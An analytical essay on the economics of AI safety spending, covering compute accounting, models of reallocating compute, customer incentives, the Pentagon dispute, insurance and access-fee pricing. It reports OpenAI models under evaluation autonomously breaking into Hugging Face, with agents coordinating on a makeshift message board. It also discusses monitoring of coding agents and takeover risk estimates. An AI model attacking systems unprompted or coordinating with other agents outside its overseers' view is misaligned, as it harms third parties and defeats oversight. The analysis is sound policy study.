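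The loss from withholding a model may be smaller when chips are scarce. Anthropic told investors that demand for computing had historically exceeded its capacity (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If customers are waiting, a company that withholds a new model can use the chips to run an older one, and it loses only the difference in what the two models earn. Anthropic has also narrowed its promise to hold back dangerous models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the revised policy commits the company to doing so only while it is ahead of its rivals.

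### Safety work that also sells

Spending is hardest to classify when it goes to training that makes a model both safer and more valuable. OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as alignment research. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the answers they prefer. The method made models somewhat less offensive and much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Training a coding agent not to delete its user's files is similar, because the agent does less damage and customers will pay more for it. Security spending also protects the developer's revenue, since anyone who stole a closed model's weights could sell access to it.

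Suppose a developer spends $100m on making its agents more reliable, and would have spent $80m of that for sales alone. A gross measure, which counts everything that improves safety, gives $100m. An incremental measure, which counts only what the developer would not have spent for profit, gives $20m. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a rule that would give zero, because it counts any computing that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety.

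Dean and Larsen's strict rule suits their purpose of verifying that developers have slowed down. If dual-purpose work counted as safety, a developer could relabel its ordinary research as safety and continue it. The rule is less useful for studying business models. If customers begin to pay for reliable agents, a developer will probably do more reliability work, nearly all of it for commercial reasons. Gross safety spending would rise, while incremental spending might fall. The gross measure is better for studying whether a business model leads to more safety work, and the incremental measure for studying how much profit a developer will sacrifice. Only the gross measure is practical for outsiders, because they can't observe what a company would have spent if it cared only about sales.

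### Larger budgets and better technology

Two developers that spend the same amount on safety can get very different results. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, separates the size of a developer's safety budget from the quality of its safety technology in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The budget is how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety, whether by running more checks or refusing to deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce. Better technology gives it more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

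Suppose a developer will let monitoring slow its coding agents by 5%, and the best monitor it can run within that limit catches half of their harmful actions. It could catch more through better technology, such as a new monitor that catches 80% with the same delay, or through more investment, such as accepting a 10% delay to run the old monitor more thoroughly. If it is content to catch half, it could instead use the new monitor to reduce the delay to, say, 2%. Its safety investment, measured by the delay it accepts, would then fall without making anyone less safe, so investment figures alone can't show which developer is safest.

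This model assumes that the developer chooses whichever measures reduce risk most for their cost. Redwood Research describes two situations where this is plausible. In one, the developer takes the risks as seriously as its critics do but can't slow down much, because a rival is close behind and it thinks the rival would be worse. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to some total cost, perhaps because valuable employees might otherwise quit, and it lets those employees choose the concessions.

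Capability research can increase the safety budget of a developer that takes the risks seriously. If each gain in capability is worth less to the developer than the last, a more powerful developer will trade more of its progress for safety. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice than in theory, because advances leak to other companies.

The model fails when pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. An outside risk assessor has to persuade a particular audience, so the developer works on whatever that audience finds convincing. Legislators have to choose safeguards in advance and prefer ones that inspectors can check. Employees may object to whatever they happen to notice. The developer then chooses the cheapest measures that satisfy its critics, and these may do little to reduce the risk. Paying customers could distort the choice in the same way.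 A bank may insist on protection for its own data and have no view on whether the next AI model could escape its developer's control.

A legal limit on the risk itself would restore the incentive to find the most efficient measures. Redwood Research thinks such a limit is unlikely to work, because it expects developers to run an annual risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20%. Regulators who believed that figure would take much more drastic action, and the rest would probably accept overly optimistic risk assessments.

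Safeguards can also fail because nobody applied them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing filters on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic had already paid to develop the filters, but it overlooked these platforms in its February 2026 risk report. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

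### Counting papers, people and chips

No AI developer appears to publish an audited figure for its safety or security spending, so outsiders have counted what they can observe. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Gan concludes that developers don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of each company's research that is about safety from its publications. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind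 and falling clearly at Anthropic.

The fall at Anthropic doesn't show that the company cut its safety research. If a developer publishes eight safety posts out of ten one year and twelve out of thirty the next, safety's share halves even though the number of safety posts grows by half. The author suggests that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may have become more vocal. The comparison between companies is weaker still, because a paper in DeepMind's index and a post on OpenAI's blog represent very different amounts of work. Counting publications also misses most security work, because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker.

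Staff numbers have similar problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The total depends on whether engineers who make agents more reliable count as safety staff. A headcount also leaves out computing, which costs developers more than salaries do and determines which experiments researchers can run.

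Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an estimate of how the company divides its computing. Safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

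The 6% figure covers a single week and relies on labels that Gan describes as best-effort. It leaves out salaries and delays, and probably also the filters that run when customers use Claude. It still allows a rough estimate in dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56bn on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year was not for serving paying customers. If research accounted for 73% of the $5.56bn, and safety for 6% of that, safety computing cost about $240m in the quarter, or 2% of revenue. The true figure could be lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, or higher, because 73% is a minimum.

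Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can check how many chips a company has more easily than what they were used for. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every job with its owner, code and data, classify the jobs, publish the totals about every two weeks, and describe a random sample of the projects they classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the results. They think that, with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is small compared with the 64% that goes to capability research in their illustrative example, but larger than the 4% that goes to other research. So the method could show whether a developer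 had slowed down but might not show whether it had kept a promise about safety research.

In the best-known promise of this kind, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The pledge was less generous than it sounded because it excluded computing power OpenAI secured later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, an amount equal to 20% of the total in mid-2023 would have been about 7% of the total a year later and 2% a year after that.

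OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving 20%. Refused requests are more direct evidence of a trade-off than trends in blog posts, though they don't show how OpenAI used the chips.

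### What safety computing displaces

Anthropic commits to buying most of its computing years ahead, and renting more at short notice is expensive. So in the short run, extra computing for safety research mostly has to be taken from serving customers or from capability research. Gan built a formal model to work out which choice leaves customers better off for the same reduction in risk.

The model covers one developer over 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At the start, the developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while keeping customers' loss of service within a set limit. Gan took the starting risk of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeated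 the main calculations with 25%.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. If *s* is safety's share of computing, the speed of learning relative to the start is ½ + ½√(*s*/5%). Without any dedicated computing, learning would continue at half its original speed, and doubling the share from 5% to 10% would speed it up by only about a fifth.

If the extra computing is taken from serving customers, every advance in capability still arrives on schedule, but customers get less service until then. If it is taken from capability research, advances arrive later. This gives safety researchers more time before each new danger, but the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that is freed when capability research is finished.

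Gan compares taking more computing from customers with taking it from capability research, starting from a point where customers have already given up 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months. At that point, safety's share has risen to 14.8% and the risk has fallen from 75% to 58%. Taking computing from capability research then reduces the risk 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, but the loss from doing so depends on what happens to capability research's computing at the end.

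| Source of additional safety computing | Service lost per unit of computing | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all its computing | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Customers have 35.2% of computing at this stage, and the model values their service at the square root of their computing. If their share rises to *c* when capability research ends, the value of their service rises by √(*c*/0.352) − 1. Taking computing from customers is better than taking it from capability research if this rise exceeds about 34%, which means *c* above 63.5%. If customers can then use everything except safety's original 5%, *c* is 95% and the rise is 64%, so waiting loses a lot of value and customers should give up the computing. If they only return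 to their original 45%, the rise is 13%, and capability research should give it up.

The answer also depends on how much customers have already lost, because each further cut hurts them more than the last. Once they have lost about 30% of the value of their service, taking computing from capability research does less harm than taking it from them, even if they could later use all of capability research's computing. At the 11.5% level, the same is true if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing, because taking one percentage point from a large share slows progress less. If it starts with less than 42%, taking computing from customers does less harm, even if they could never use the computing that capability research releases.

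Estimates for real developers fall on both sides of the 64% threshold. Gan cites figures that put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. An estimated 73% or more of Anthropic's computing went to uses other than serving paying customers in early 2026, which suggests that extra safety computing should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, which could be large enough to bring the research share below 64% and reverse this conclusion.

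At the 11.5% level, when computing is moved to safety matters more than where it is taken from. The best plan that takes computing only from customers puts more than a third of all computing into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the risk to 51%, compared with 58% for a constant share. Starting early helps because safety knowledge protects against every later danger, and because customers lose less while the stock of chips is small. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

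Work that improves both safety and capabilities makes regulation harder too. If a regulator has to fix constant shares in advance, not knowing how productive safety research will be adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk, as long as that research doesn't also speed up capabilities. If it might, the added risk can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator can't tell how much safety research customers can afford. A rule that sets aside computing for safety would therefore need to specify how to count work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

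Gan's percentages illustrate an assumed scenario, and the break-even point is very sensitive to the assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Varying that assumption moves the break-even point from 43% to 240%, and a figure above 100% means that the computing should always come from capability research. Some short-run estimates of demand for tokens point towards the high end.

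The model also has no prices, and its developer does what the regulator decides. A real developer would compare the revenue it loses by serving fewer customers with the lead it loses by slowing its research. Gan infers from Anthropic's unmet demand that the company values computing for research above what customers would pay for it. The model favours taking Anthropic's safety computing from research, but if Gan is right, that is the use the company would be least willing to cut.

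## Which customers pay for safety

Developers will probably do more safety work if customers pay for it. In their May 2026 paper on how AI companies make money, Gertz and Kilcrease argue that some customers have much more reason to pay than others. The more a customer would be hurt by a failure, the more it wants safety, and developers adapt their products to the customers they expect to earn most from. If both premises hold, the amount of safety work will depend partly on whether developers earn most from businesses, consumers, governments or their own internal use.

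Gertz and Kilcrease wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. They drew on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews with developers, chip companies, investors, business users, economists and officials. They describe the incentives that each market would create and expect most developers to face a mixture of them, but they do not claim that one kind of market leads to safer AI.

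### Who bears the cost of a failure

Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $100m accident from 2% to 1%, preventing an expected $1m of harm a year. A customer that would bear a fifth of the damage gains only $200,000 a year, so it won't pay for a safeguard that costs $500,000 a year, even though the safeguard prevents twice as much harm as it costs. The other $800,000 is an externality, because the benefit goes to people outside the transaction.

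Customers also have to notice the difference. Some safety work improves the product they use every day, but they may never see the results of the rest.

| Safety work | Who gains most | What the buyer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training agents not to delete files | The buyer | Fewer accidents in daily use |
| Protecting customers' data | The buyer and its own clients | Contract terms, audits, leaks |
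| Blocking help with bioweapons | The public | Mostly refusals, some of them mistaken |
| Securing model weights | The developer and the public | Almost nothing |
| Containing models during tests | Other companies and the public | Nothing, until a model gets out |

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model is an extreme example of safety for outsiders rather than customers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found a dangerous number of unknown flaws in software, and released the model only to approved users who would use it to strengthen their defences. Everyone who relied on the flawed software stood to benefit, but most of Anthropic's customers couldn't buy its best model.

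Even safety that benefits the buyer may not sell if the buyer can't tell which products have it. George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a business values an AI service at $110 with a safeguard and $100 without it, but can't tell which services have it. If half of them do, the business will offer about $105 for any service. A developer that spends $7 on the safeguard gets the same $105 as a rival that spends nothing, so it earns more by dropping the safeguard. Once every developer has done so, the price falls to $100, and nobody supplies the safeguard even though it was worth $10 to the buyer and cost only $7.

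Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards take up 5–16% of the computing that leading developers use for inference. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference per dollar of revenue in 2025, so at those rates its safeguards would cost 3–10 cents per dollar of revenue. A customer worried about safety could easily pay that much, but a developer could also save the money by cutting safeguards if customers didn't notice.

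### The four end markets

Businesses can lose a lot from an AI system that leaks data or breaks down. Gertz and Kilcrease expect established companies to be cautious, especially in heavily regulated industries, where a failure could disrupt essential services and lead to lawsuits. Their IT and security departments also monitor how employees use AI and may notice when it behaves strangely. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market. If they do, developers might compete to show that their models are reliable and that people can understand how they work.

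But businesses can't easily compare the safety of products. With each new model, developers publish a model card describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. The cards follow no common standard, and their main readers seem to be technical developers. Outside assessments by Epoch AI and METR are aimed mostly at researchers. A hospital choosing between two applications, perhaps built on the same model, would struggle to tell from these documents which is riskier for its patients. It might buy a riskier product than it wanted, or buy nothing.

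Cautious businesses can also protect themselves without paying developers anything. A bank can stop an AI agent from making payments, or ban it altogether. In the Census Bureau surveys that Gertz and Kilcrease cite, only 18% of American businesses used AI for any purpose. Restrictions like the bank's reduce every developer's revenue and give no advantage to the ones that do more safety work.

Consumers bear less of the harm from a failure. Someone may worry that a chatbot will leak their medical questions, but not that the same model helps criminals attack a hospital. Consumers also rarely study the terms of online services, and they know far less than developers about a product's risks. Developers that depend on advertising or heavy use for revenue may have further reasons to neglect safety.

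Consumers' indifference would matter less if courts made developers pay for harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Legal scholars cited by Gertz and Kilcrease think it probably doesn't protect AI developers, because the model generates the text itself. Courts are already hearing cases about people who talked intensively with chatbots before killing themselves or others. If developers lose, they will have to pay for such harm whether or not consumers ask for safeguards.

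A government has to deal with a wider range of harms than any other customer, since it must respond to a large cyberattack or an epidemic no matter who causes it. Its armed forces also need systems that behave predictably. But governments use force and carry out surveillance, and they may press a developer to remove limits that protect the people subjected to either. They also disagree about what counts as misuse, and Gertz and Kilcrease think the danger is greater when the government is not democratic.

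A developer may decide that a model it uses only internally needs fewer safeguards because no outside customer will see it, but the model could still leak. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a biotechnology company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Selling the same model to any willing buyer, however, would let far more people misuse it. Gertz and Kilcrease don't say which danger is greater, but they recommend that developers tell the government about serious risks from both their internal models and the models they sell.

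A developer that uses its own model is also a kind of customer. It wants an agent that won't corrupt its experiments, just as a bank wants one that won't corrupt its accounts. The developer has much less reason to care whether the agent damages somebody else's computers.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic presents safety as part of what it offers. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said at a WIRED event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI, and compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing crash tests. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

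This is weak evidence that customers pay for safety, since companies write S-1s for investors. The same page also suggests that safety and profit can conflict, and that safer products don't always earn more. There, the company tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

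Axios credited Anthropic's rapid growth to its early focus on business customers, which explains the growth at least as well as demand for safety does. A customer that chooses Claude because it makes fewer coding mistakes is paying for a kind of safety, but may not care whether Claude refuses to help with a bioweapon.

Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic for narrowing its promise to hold back dangerous models, a promise that mainly benefits people other than its customers. The company narrowed it early in 2026, and its run-rate revenue grew by about 70% between May and the end of October. Revenue might have grown faster if the promise had stayed in place, but any loss of business was too small to see.

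According to Gertz and Kilcrease, many customers choose closed models for their better capabilities and convenience, even though equivalent open-weight models cost about 90% less. To show that customers pay for safety itself, a developer would have to offer the same model with and without a safeguard at different prices, or publish contracts in which customers paid extra for a safeguard.

### The Pentagon dispute

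Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax these terms, and Anthropic refused. In emails that a court later released, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, argued about limits on what Claude could do, not about whether the Pentagon could have access to it, The Next Web reports.

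The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, as Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). She permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged there, including an order for federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

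A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one, under a separate law on the security of government supply chains. The court's reasoning, described in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), was that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, and found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear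 its Pentagon case*).

Restrictions that Anthropic regards as safeguards thus became part of the case for calling Claude a security risk. Gertz and Kilcrease's two claims about governments can both be true here. The Pentagon wanted a dependable product, meaning one that does what military users ask. Anthropic's limits protected people who had no say in the contract, such as civilians near an autonomous weapon.

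The Pentagon's technology chief confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). This is the clearest case of a large customer leaving a developer over safety terms, and the developer it left had the stricter terms. But the Pentagon's ban required military users to leave, so the figure doesn't show how many would have done so by choice. Other parts of the government may want something different. The Pentagon reaffirmed the ban in September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Curi writes in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) that the administration is not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

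After OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, TechCrunch reported a surge in people deleting ChatGPT's app and downloading Claude. This counts against the view that consumers ignore harm to others. Still, Claude's app is free to download, and these users may have been objecting to the government more than looking for a safer product.

Anthropic lost little revenue directly by refusing. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200m, about what the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Losing contractors' business could cost it much more. The dispute therefore can't show what Anthropic would do if its income depended on defence. It also can't show that a change in income altered Anthropic's safety decisions, because its decision to refuse caused the loss of income.

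### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, the two models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026), a swarm of at least 1,200 agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

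The incident supports Gertz and Kilcrease's worry about internal use. No customer was using the models, and an outside company suffered much of the harm. Keeping a model inside the company means fewer people can misuse it, but that didn't help here because the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

A writer on an online forum argues that the break-in gave developers much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. In this account, developers do as much safety work as their business interests justify, which depends on how worried companies, governments and the public are. OpenAI's safety work had not kept up with its models' abilities, which made a visible accident more likely, and when one happened, people became more worried.

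The same mechanism would also limit how safe developers become. As they do more safety work, accidents become rarer, people worry less, and developers have less commercial reason to spend more. Safety would settle at a level where accidents are just rare enough for customers and governments to tolerate. The forum writer adds that the mechanism works only while accidents serve as warnings. Once AI systems are capable of taking over, a safety failure might be a takeover, and developers would have no chance to respond.

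OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, describes new training environments that will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. Cross reports that OpenAI also slowed its research. Both changes fit the forum writer's argument, but customers may not have caused them, since OpenAI also had to consider regulators and courts. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A successful lawsuit would make OpenAI pay for harm to outsiders even if none of its customers cared about it.

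The break-in alarmed some business buyers, but customers didn't leave OpenAI in large numbers. The chief innovation officer of Presidio, a large American IT supplier, called the incident "extremely scary". Yet OpenAI's monthly revenue was about two-thirds higher in September 2026 than in March, though it might have grown faster without the break-in. Customers may have stayed partly because they doubted that rivals were safer. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*, written for corporate security chiefs, also discusses an incident at Anthropic.

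### What insurance could do

Insurance could help businesses that can't judge a model's safety for themselves. An insurer that covers losses from AI has to estimate how likely they are, and it can charge less to companies that use safer products. Suppose a company spends $1m a year on AI, and its insurer expects losses of $100,000 with one supplier and $60,000 with another. If the premium reflects the $40,000 difference, the company can pay the safer supplier 4% more and be no worse off. That would cover safeguards at the lower end of the 3–10% range.

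So far many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI from their policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance. Insurers have seen few AI accidents from which to estimate future losses. Cyber insurance traditionally covers attacks by people, so the attack on Hugging Face raised a more basic problem. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that insurers are still working out whether an AI agent counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions.

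An exclusion could make a business more careful, because the business would bear its own losses. That works only if the business knows about the exclusion, and Lucas writes that most clients haven't checked their policies. Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, makes the same point in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026). She adds that standard cybersecurity measures didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, but if the figure is roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their checklists for ordinary hacking.

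Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would profit directly from preventing accidents, but with $10m of new funding it could cover only modest losses.

Insurance is least useful for the largest harms to outsiders. A policy pays out only up to a limit, and a company can't lose more than it owns, so neither the insurer nor the developer has a financial reason to prevent harm beyond those amounts. For smaller losses, Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that independent bodies certify models, which would give insurers a basis for their prices, and that legislators clarify how developers, application companies and users should share liability.

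### What government purchasing rules could do

A government agency can refuse to buy any model that hasn't passed certain tests. A developer that wants the contract then has to pay for the tests and fix the problems they reveal. If it sells the same model to everyone, its other customers also benefit. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that private companies could copy the government's requirements, and that developers could use government approval to attract cautious businesses. This would also make products easier to compare, provided the agencies hire people who can evaluate AI systems.

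The Pentagon dispute is a warning about relying on customers to pay for safety. The Pentagon used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 against Anthropic, although the law was meant to make government purchases safer. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* points out that the appeals court read the law broadly, which could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Other customers would then find it harder to learn which limits a developer had agreed to drop. The EU's AI Act wouldn't fill this gap for military purchases, because it excludes defence.

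The effect of a purchasing rule depends on whom it protects. Requiring models to reliably carry out users' instructions would have supported the Pentagon's position, while requiring them to refuse certain uses would have supported Anthropic's.

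## How access fees affect a supplier's safety spending

When a chatbot gives bad advice, the business that built it on another company's model usually takes the blame, while the developer that trained the model may lose nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show that such a developer still has a commercial reason to make its product safer, because cautious business customers will pay more for access to a safer product. How much the developer gains depends partly on whether customers pay by the token or by subscription.

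Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use the same language model to deal with customers. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the supplier to do more safety training.

### One supplier and its competing customers

The game has four stages:

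1. The supplier decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each customer bargains separately with the supplier over its access fee.
3. Each customer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The customers decide how much to produce, and their combined output determines the prices they can charge.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and can work out how the others will respond later, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last stage.

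| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | Number of customers, at least two |
| *γ* | Similarity of the customers' products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) |
| *φ* | The supplier's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| *n* | Safety training by the supplier, in training examples |
| *k* | Safety training added by each customer, in training examples |
| *ρ* | How well the supplier's examples carry over to a customer's own task, from 0 to 1 |
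| *b* | Accident costs, per unit of output, that more training could remove |
| *β* | How quickly those costs fall as training increases |
| *λ* | What a customer pays for one more example |
| *A* | How much profit a customer loses when its cost per unit rises by one |

A customer's protection is *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the number of its own examples and *n* is the number of the supplier's. The exponent *ρ* discounts the supplier's examples because they are less relevant to the customer's business. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 examples from the supplier are worth 10 of the customer's own. Avoidable accidents cost the customer *b* divided by its protection to the power *β*. If *β* is 0.5, the customer needs four times the protection to halve those costs. Tsoy bases this formula on scaling laws, the regular pattern of AI models making fewer errors as their training data grows.

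### Why a supplier with no accident costs still invests

A customer adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The customer's target for protection is therefore (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)), regardless of what the supplier has done. If the target is 100 and the supplier's training already provides 25, the customer adds 75. The customer will accept a higher fee because the supplier's training has saved it the cost of 25 examples.

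Suppose more training by the supplier would save each of ten customers $20,000 on their own safety work. The supplier gets a fraction *φ* of each customer's gain through bargaining. If *φ* is 0.5 and customers pay by subscription, the supplier collects another $10,000 from each, or $100,000 in total. If the training costs less than that, the supplier will do it, even though it never pays for an accident.

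If the training costs $150,000, the supplier won't do it, even though it would save the customers a total of $200,000. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The customers would be better off paying for the training together, but each bargains alone, and only after the supplier has decided how much training to do.

A supplier in a stronger bargaining position therefore invests more. If *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and *ρ* is 0.5, the supplier's own investment rises by 44%, as long as customers still add some training. Real suppliers seem to bargain over fees. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. In Tsoy's model, a supplier that can hold out for higher fees has more reason to make its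 product safe.

### Token fees and subscriptions

Tsoy uses "subscription" to mean that the customer pays the supplier's inference cost for each token it uses, plus a lump sum that doesn't depend on use, unlike a chatbot's flat monthly fee. With a token fee, the supplier makes all its profit by charging more per token than it spends on inference.

The lump sum doesn't affect how much a customer produces. A higher token fee raises the cost of every unit the customer sells, so it produces less and its rivals produce more. The customer pays the fee and also loses some profit to its rivals. With ten customers and a *γ* of 0.9, it loses about $1.66 for every dollar the supplier receives.

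Under either kind of fee, bargaining costs the customer a fraction *φ* of its gain. The supplier receives all of that under a subscription, but under token fees it receives only

*φ*(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)) / (2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))).

For ten customers and a *γ* of 0.9, this is *φ* × (1.1 × 10.1)/(2 × 9.2), or about 0.60*φ*. In the earlier example, the supplier would collect about $60,000 from its customers instead of $100,000. It would turn down $80,000 training that it would have done under subscriptions.

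The supplier's share differs between token fees and subscriptions only because its customers compete with each other. If their products are unrelated, *γ* is 0 and the supplier gets the same share under both fees. Even when very many customers sell identical products, its share under token fees is more than half its share under subscriptions.

| Customers | Similarity of products (*γ*) | Supplier's share under token fees | Supplier's own investment, compared with subscriptions |
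|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.94*φ* | 88% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.81*φ* | 66% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.80*φ* | 64% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.60*φ* | 36% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.56*φ* | 31% |

The last column assumes that *ρ* is 0.5 and that customers still add some training of their own. Investment then depends on the square of the supplier's share, and 0.60 squared is about 0.36.

But the customers' protection doesn't change in this situation, because they make up the difference. Suppose ten customers each have a target of 100, an example costs a customer $1 and the supplier 10 cents, and *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5.

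| | Supplier's examples | Protection they provide | Examples each customer adds | Total cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token fees | 228 | 15 | 85 | $872 |
| Subscriptions | 625 | 25 | 75 | $812 |
| Cheapest for everyone together | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | $750 |

Each customer's protection is 100 in all three cases, so accidents are equally common. Token fees only make safety more expensive, because ten customers separately pay for work the supplier could have done once. One developer could therefore spend almost three times as much on safety as another without making its customers' products any safer.

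Token fees reduce safety when the supplier's training already exceeds the customers' target and the customers add no protection of their own. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5, the supplier then invests about 67% as much as under subscriptions, protection is about 82% as high, and avoidable accidents cost about 11% more per unit of output. Small businesses that use a model without modifying it are probably closer to this case than large ones with their own engineers.

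Real contracts lie between the two kinds of fee. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic charges mostly by usage but has been trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. The minimum works somewhat like a lump sum, and the discount brings the price of extra use closer to its cost.

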